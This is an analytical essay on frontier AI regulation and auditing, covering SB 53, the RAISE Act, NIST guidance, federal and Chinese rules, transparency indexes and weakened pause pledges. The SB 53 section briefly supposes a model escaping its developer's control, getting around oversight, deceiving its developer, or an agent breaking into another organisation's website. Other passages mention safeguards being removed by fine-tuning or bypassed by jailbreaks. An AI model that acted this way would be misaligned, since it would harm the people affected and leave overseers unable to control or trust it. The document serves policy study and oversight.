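Suppose a company has fully assessed a large model offered through an API and now wants to sell a smaller, cheaper version. If the small model scores lower on every relevant test and runs behind the same filters, it should qualify. If the company wants to publish the small model's weights, the model probably fails the third condition, because users can remove the filters and retrain it. To meet that condition, the company would have to show that the safeguards made no difference to the original finding.

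This uses comparison better than DeepSeek's lowest tier, where a competitor's release can be enough to lighten the review, because the reference model must itself be acceptably safe. Negligible differences can still add up, so a provider should keep comparing new models with the original reference model instead of the latest one.

### California and New York

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

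A frontier model under SB 53 is a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and has more to do:

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also the results of catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
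| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | No | Yes |

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law limits this to routes such as help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from its developer's control. The tiers are based on size and revenue, but the requirements address a small number of extreme harms, so they don't cover a voice cloner built for fraud, whatever its developer's revenue.

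California's reports go to the public, whereas the EU's comparable disclosures go to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Companies that already include the required information in a system card have met the reporting requirement.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Publishing weights and opening an API both count as deployment because each makes the model available to others. The main difference is that publishing the weights ends the developer's task of securing them. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists the security of unreleased weights among the topics the developer's framework must cover.

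The law's most distinctive part covers models that stay inside the company. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

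This fills only a little of the gap in the Partnership on AI's short list for closed frontier models. The state receives a summary of what the developer concluded, but the developer doesn't have to use any particular test, and outsiders can't check the result. The incident rules are narrow as well. Lawmakers limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. An agent that breaks into another organisation's website and injures nobody may not meet the definition, unless it deceived its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

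The maximum penalty also fell during negotiations, from $10 million to $1 million. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. SB 53 works mainly through publicity, since breaking a published promise embarrasses a company more than a $1 million fine does.

The threshold is the larger problem. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it, so they are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic published system cards for new models anyway, but a less forthcoming company could release an equally capable model in California without publishing any report. However, the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions each year from 2027.

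New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026. The original version combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version uses California's two classes of developer. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) shows that the Act copies California's framework requirements. The Act also requires the same kind of report at release.

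New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's law also differs in letting the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, a power that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls broad, so the two laws may diverge again. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the New York law's starting date, so a developer releasing a model this month needs only the California report.

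### NIST's draft on misuse

NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1, comes closest to tailored guidance among official US documents. It covers models that could help people cause serious harm, for instance with biological weapons or cyber attacks. It guides providers through anticipating misuse, planning, preventing theft, measuring the risk, deciding on release, responding to misuse afterwards, and reporting. This is roughly the order in which a provider does the work, which the general framework of 2023 does not follow.

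The first draft, from July 2024, drew complaints from several sides. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software industry association SIIA, objected that misuse risk depends on openness and on who can access the weights, and that treating all models alike would produce unsuitable advice. They proposed assessing marginal risk and giving more attention to companies other than the developer.

The second draft, of January 2025, partly did this. NIST gave marginal risk more emphasis, added material for other companies in the supply chain, and adapted the guidance for open models, whose providers have to decide before publication whether the risk is acceptable. The scope remained narrow, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a US advocacy group, welcomed NIST's openness about this and pointed out that the guidelines don't help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination.

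Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and the draft's progress since then is unclear. In a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), the project's active status could be confirmed only up to 14 August 2025. The draft is still worth reading for its method. It is not binding, and a provider that cites it should give the version and date.

### Federal review and three bills

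In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary review of powerful models. Agencies use classified tests of a model's hacking ability, rather than its compute, to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

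Developers may feel they have little choice in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the system "voluntary" in name only, citing the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered. A capability threshold is better in principle than a compute threshold, but providers can't prepare for it if they aren't allowed to see it.

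A separate accord between the White House and frontier developers now has its first deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), reports that the accord is nonbinding.

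Three proposals in Congress would replace these arrangements with law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised **FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to verify models.
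- Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act**, introduced on 3 December, also uses independent verifiers but requires approval before a company can release an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment.

The SAFE AI Act would most change the position of closed models, since a developer would have to meet government standards before its own staff used a new system. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties and emergency powers. Most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim considers its biggest problem. By comparison, OpenAI released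 GPT-6 Astra to the public less than a month after first warning about its hacking ability.

### China's rules and the treatment of open source

China's main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies that develop a model without offering such a service, so research and internal use are excluded. Publishing a model's weights therefore brings fewer duties under these rules than running a public chatbot, though anyone who uses the weights to offer a public service must follow the rules.

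TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, warns in version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (September 2025) that flaws in a published foundation model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can adapt open models for their own use. The framework is voluntary and sets no capability limit above which a provider should keep its weights private, so DeepSeek and Z.AI have had to set that limit themselves.

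Export rules may soon matter more. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' access through a website, app or API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

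The strictest treatment falls on a company that installs a private model on a foreign customer's servers. This makes sense as trade policy, because there is no point protecting a secret once it is public. It is backwards as risk management, because the company knows who holds the private copy but can't know who holds copies of public weights. The word "already" in the exemption also creates uncertainty for Chinese providers. Weights that are on the internet today are clearly exempt, but a first release of new weights might still need a simplified licence.

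### One model released in two ways

A hypothetical American company has $2 billion in revenue and a language model that took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It can sell access through an API or publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. It then trains a successor with 50 times as much compute, 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and faces the same choice. Both models are available in the EU and California.

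| Duty | First model, API | First model, open weights | Successor, API | Successor, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: technical documentation, and information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU: representative in the Union | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU: copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU: systemic-risk assessment and incident reports | No | No | Yes | Yes |
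| California: report at release, incident reports and safety framework | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| California: summaries on internal use | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both: security for the weights | No | No | Yes | Until publication |

Publishing the first model's weights removes several EU documentation duties and changes nothing in California. The company therefore has the fewest documentation duties under the type of release that gives it the least control over the model. It doesn't lose a testing duty, because neither law requires a safety test of this model under any type of release. Any testing has to come from the voluntary guidance.

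The successor is above every threshold, and the two columns are almost the same, but the API and the download require different work. For the API, the company can point to its filters, identity checks and account bans when it reports to the EU's AI Office under the Code of Practice, and has to show that jailbreaks don't easily defeat them. For the download, it has to show that the risk is acceptable even after someone fine-tunes the model to remove its safeguards.

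In California, the company could publish nearly the same report for the API release and the release of the weights. The reports would describe different restrictions on use, probably terms of service for the API and a licence for the weights. SB 53 doesn't require the company to test a modified copy of the model, but if the company promises to do so in its own framework, it could face a penalty for breaking that promise.

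If the company releases the model through an API and as a download on the same day, it should base its EU risk assessment on the download, because an attacker who finds the API well guarded will use the download instead.

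## Checking whether the guidance is followed and works

A provider can file every document that the law requires and still have put its model in the wrong category, skipped practices that it claims to follow, or prevented no harm. Checking its work means answering three separate questions:

| Question | Good evidence | Weak substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Did the provider choose the right category? | Test results, a list of what outsiders receive, and a second rating by another team | The provider's own statement of the tier |
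| Did it carry out the practices? | Dated records, interviews with staff, and drills that the auditor watches | A published policy |
| Did the practices reduce harm? | Rates of misuse and accidents before and after a change | A fall in the number of reported incidents |

The answers can differ. For example, a company might classify its voice-cloning model correctly and verify every customer, while fraudsters switch to a model they can download. Most independent reviews cover only the second question, and they rely largely on what companies publish.

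### The Berkeley profile

Auditors need a standard to compare practices with. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) provides one based on the NIST framework. It covers NIST's subcategories under govern, map, measure and manage, and adds advice for developers of large general-purpose models. It also draws on ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard for AI risk management.

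The profile covers open-weight and closed models, research projects, and models that only the developer's staff will use. The researchers reason that people with access could misuse a model in any of these cases. A developer therefore can't exempt a model from the profile by calling it research or keeping it in-house. The profile doesn't cover small single-purpose systems.

Nine steps form the minimum. The places to look are suggestions for an auditor and not part of the profile:

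| Minimum step | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Revisit the other steps before each major decision to continue or stop | Minutes of the decision |
| Take on the risk work that the company is best placed to do | Agreements with companies that build on the model |
| Set limits on acceptable risk | Safety framework |
| List foreseeable uses and abuses | System card |
| Identify possible severe or catastrophic effects | System card or risk report |
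| Attack the model in tests | Test records and outside testers' reports |
| Track important risks that nobody can measure yet | Internal risk register |
| Apply controls throughout the model's life | Logs and settings from each stage |
| Report risk factors to people inside and outside the company | Published documents and notices to customers |

Some of the more detailed advice is easy to check. For frontier models, Barrett and colleagues suggest increasing training compute no more than about threefold at a time and testing the model after each increase. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations would take at least three increases, because two threefold increases multiply compute only by nine. An auditor can ask for the date and result of each test.

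The advice on open weights is harder to check. A provider should first offer restricted access, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over "a sufficient time period". The profile doesn't specify how long that is, so an auditor couldn't tell whether Z.AI's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was long enough.

Version 1.1, from January 2025, appears to be the latest, although the researchers hoped to update it annually. It mostly leaves agents to future versions. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes a separate profile for agents, which the same Berkeley centre published in February 2026. An auditor of a model that runs commands should use both documents.

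### Testing the profile on released models

The Berkeley team tried out the first version of the profile on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They rated how far each developer had fulfilled each step as high, medium or low, or as "unclear" when they found too little information (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023, *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*). For version 1.1, the team moved the exercise to a separate document and tested newer models.

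The researchers present the 2023 exercise as an illustration of what the steps mean for real systems. They worked only from public information and applied the steps after release, whereas a developer would apply them during development. The sample was also narrow, since all four models came from large companies and only Llama 2 had downloadable weights. The test didn't compare harm from models with high and low ratings, so it can't show that following the profile makes a model safer.

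The "unclear" rating is still worth copying. Suppose an auditor checks 20 practices and finds evidence that the provider carried out 12 and skipped two, but no evidence either way for the other six. The provider's real score is between 60% and 90%. Counting the unclear practices as skipped gives 60%, and excluding them gives 86% (12 of 14). Reporting either figure alone would hide how much the auditor doesn't know.

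### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids this problem by scoring disclosure, so a company rightly loses points for staying silent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on how a company built its model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on what happens after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled information for the other six, using AI agents to help search and checking the agents' findings by hand.

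The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall in the average score overstates how much less open companies became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used stricter versions of several indicators and scored four companies for the first time. Without those four, the average would have been about 49, so including them accounts for nearly half of the drop. But some companies did become less open. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* puts Meta's score at 31, down from 60, while Amazon lost only two points under the same new criteria. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

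No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with test questions. A high benchmark score may therefore partly reflect memorized answers, which matters especially to an auditor checking a capability tier. Companies usually published capability and risk results, but often disclosed too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests.

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that didn't. This doesn't show that signing made them more open, since companies that already published more may have been more willing to sign.

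### Grades for safety frameworks

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven expert reviewers graded nine companies on what they do, not only what they disclose. They used 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Two areas are especially relevant here: "safety frameworks", which covers how a company plans to identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, and "risk assessment", which covers the tests it has carried out.

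| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.AI | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Five of the nine did worse on risk assessment than on frameworks, and only Google DeepMind did better. This may be because writing a policy is easier than carrying it out, but most of the differences are small and the two areas are judged by different criteria. Even the better frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a threshold to a release decision.

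The grades are useful for finding weak spots but too coarse for judging a particular model. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute published only averages. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, so reviewers had less evidence about them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) says the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

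Some grades are also out of date. The reviewers told DeepSeek and Z.AI to publish full safety frameworks. DeepSeek has since published its policy on systemic risk, and Z.AI has published the framework for open-weight models that it wrote with Concordia AI.

### Open-weight and closed developers compared

Publishing weights does not make a developer open about anything else. Wan and colleagues treat the availability of weights as one indicator out of 100, and their results for the other 99 vary widely. They classify developers by their flagship model:

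| Group in the 2025 transparency index | Average score |
|---|---|
| All five developers with an open flagship model | 50 |
| Of these, IBM and AI21 Labs | 81 |
| Of these, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba | 30 |
| The other eight developers | 35 |

The average of 50 is misleading because IBM and AI21 Labs raise it. The three most influential open developers disclosed slightly less than the companies without an open flagship model. IBM and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, as do all three of the index's highest scorers, so the type of customer may affect disclosure more than the release type does.

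A safety benchmark allows a more direct comparison of models. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists results from a Stanford test called HELM AIR, which has a maximum score of 1. Four open-weight models averaged 0.63 and four closed ones 0.74, but the groups overlapped a great deal. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 scored 0.79, above Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.74, and all four open-weight models beat xAI's closed Grok-4, which scored 0.40. The scores don't show how an open-weight model behaves after someone has removed its safety training.

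Mistral told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's approach penalises open-weight developers, because businesses that download a model decide how to adapt it and can add their own controls. The complaint has some merit, since one of the institute's indicators measures how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, which is much harder once anyone can download the weights. But a developer can publish a safety framework and test its model before release whether or not it makes the weights public. OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss shows that an open-weight provider can do more testing than many closed ones.

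It would help to know what share of open-weight releases come with published safety tests, but there seems to be no good count for language models. The closest is Epoch AI's survey of biological models. A useful count would record separately whether the developer tested the original model, whether it tested a modified copy, and whether it described its methods well enough for others to repeat the tests.

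### Evidence after deployment

All of these measurements concern what companies disclose, plan or test. Whether the practices reduce harm depends on what happens once people use a model, and there the evidence is thinnest. For their 2025 report, Pratt and Tanjaya held working groups and a workshop, then looked for public examples of four kinds of information:

| Information | What the review found |
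|---|---|
| Who uses the model, and for what | Little from API providers and little about open models; Anthropic's usage reports are an early exception |
| Effects on work, the environment and synthetic media | Outside researchers and campaign groups do much of the work |
| Incidents and broken rules | API providers monitor abuse, but few organisations publish summaries |
| User feedback | Feedback forms are common; summaries and accounts of what the company did are rare |

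Providers collect some of this information but mostly keep it to themselves, partly because publishing it could reveal trade secrets or invite lawsuits. No single company has all the data. The provider knows the model, the application developer sees how people use it, and contracts and privacy rules limit what they can exchange. Without agreed templates or a division of responsibility, each can say that reporting is somebody else's job. There is also little shared infrastructure for receiving reports.

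Pratt and Tanjaya recommend that providers publish totals from their own APIs now, without waiting for a standard. For open models, they suggest that application developers may be better placed to collect the information, and model providers better placed to combine it.

Counts of incidents mean little without two other figures, the amount of use and the share of incidents that the provider detects:

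**harm rate = incidents found ÷ (uses × share of incidents found)**

Suppose a provider detects 100 incidents in 10 million sessions. The next year it installs a better monitor and detects 200 in 20 million. If the new monitor raised the share of incidents detected from 25% to 50%, the true rate fell from 40 incidents per million sessions to 20, even though the published count doubled. When people download a model, the provider knows neither how often it is used nor what share of incidents is detected, so the effects of this kind of release, which nobody can reverse, are the hardest to measure.

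Even with perfect records, a provider would need something to compare them with. For common, minor harms, it could introduce a safeguard for some customers before others and compare the two groups. Delaying a safeguard would be irresponsible for severe harms, and the comparison wouldn't work for very rare ones. If catastrophes occur independently at a steady rate, going three years without one rules out only rates above about one a year, at 95% confidence. For such risks, an auditor has to rely on near misses, attempts to break the safeguards, and timed drills.

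### Choosing the category that asks least

Tailored guidance gives providers a reason to argue that the shortest list of practices applies to them. A provider can label a release as research, describe a model inside a popular product as closed, or wait until competitors' models make its frontier model look ordinary. It is hard to prove that a provider meant to avoid the guidance, because borderline choices usually have a plausible explanation.

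An auditor can look for contradictions instead. A company might advertise a model as one of the best in the world but describe it as unremarkable in its risk documents, or publish prices for a model it calls a research release. The clearest warning sign is a change of category shortly before launch with no new test result or change of access to explain it. The auditor can then work out what the provider would have had to do in the neighbouring category. If the extra work is expensive and the provider gives only one vague sentence to justify avoiding it, a second reviewer should check the classification.

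Barrett and colleagues write in their glossary that when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, it is appropriate to compare the model with others that people can already download. The best open-weight model can then count as frontier even if several closed models are stronger, so its developer can't avoid the label by pointing to those closed models. The result still depends on competitors' models.

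### Jumps at a tier boundary

A boundary can distort behaviour even when the provider applies the rules honestly. California requires a frontier developer with revenue of $501 million to publish a safety framework but not one with $499 million, though the two may pose almost the same risk.

An unusual number of models or companies just below a threshold suggests that developers are avoiding the rules that apply above it. If ten models took between 9 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations to train and only one took slightly more than 10²⁵, developers were probably stopping early to avoid the EU's systemic-risk duties. But there are few frontier models, so a cluster could be due to chance. Being far below a threshold is not suspicious in itself, since more efficient training can explain it.

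The same pattern can appear inside one company. A team may repeat a capability test until it gets a score below the limit, or stop a modification just short of the EU's one-third threshold. An auditor should ask for every run, including those the provider didn't use. Providers and regulators can both phase duties in so that they increase more gradually. A provider can also treat any score within the test's margin of error as over the limit, which removes the benefit of a lucky result.

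### Weakening a commitment when it binds

A provider can also classify its model correctly and then change what the category requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic still supports the idea of a pause, but with conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, the pauses that Anthropic and other leading developers have since endorsed would require several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under identical, verifiable terms. The argument for such conditions is that a company that stops alone falls behind less careful competitors. A developer with weaker safeguards may then release the same dangerous capability a few months later. The company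 that paused would also have less influence over safety standards and less access to the most capable models for its own research.

The institute's reviewers called such changes a "moving goalpost" and believe they have undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. The new proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. No company has promised to pause first, so each can keep supporting a pause without ever having to stop its own work.

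The critics are right that the old commitment constrained Anthropic more. A promise to stop matters most when competitors keep going, and Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise. The NIST framework, which Barrett and colleagues quote in their minimum steps, also makes no exception for competition. It recommends that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed".

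Anthropic's position is stronger for long pauses than for short ones. OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026 without waiting for anyone else, but each pause lasted two weeks or less and was for a specific repair. These pauses are weak evidence that one company could stop for a year, but they suggest Anthropic could have kept a narrower commitment, such as pausing alone for a limited time to fix a named fault.

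Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a framework, such as finding that a threshold measures the wrong thing. But loosening a rule just as a model approaches the old limit is a warning sign. To tell the two apart, an auditor can apply both versions of the framework to the latest test results. If the old version would have required a pause and the new one doesn't, the company should have to explain what it learned about the risk. A competitor's progress doesn't justify the change, because it doesn't make the company's own model safer.

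### Questions for an auditor

1. What do outsiders receive, and does the provider's chosen release type match it?
2. Who rated the model, with what tools and budget, and does a second team agree?
3. Which other category could the model fit, and what extra work would that require?
4. How close are the test results to a boundary, and did the provider keep every run?
5. Which practices have dated records, which have only a policy, and which are unclear?
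6. Has anyone outside the company tried to break the safeguards in the form that users will get?
7. What does the provider know about use, incidents and the share of incidents it misses?
8. Which commitments have changed since the last release, and would the old wording have led to a different decision?
9. Who can overrule the safety staff, and when did that last happen?
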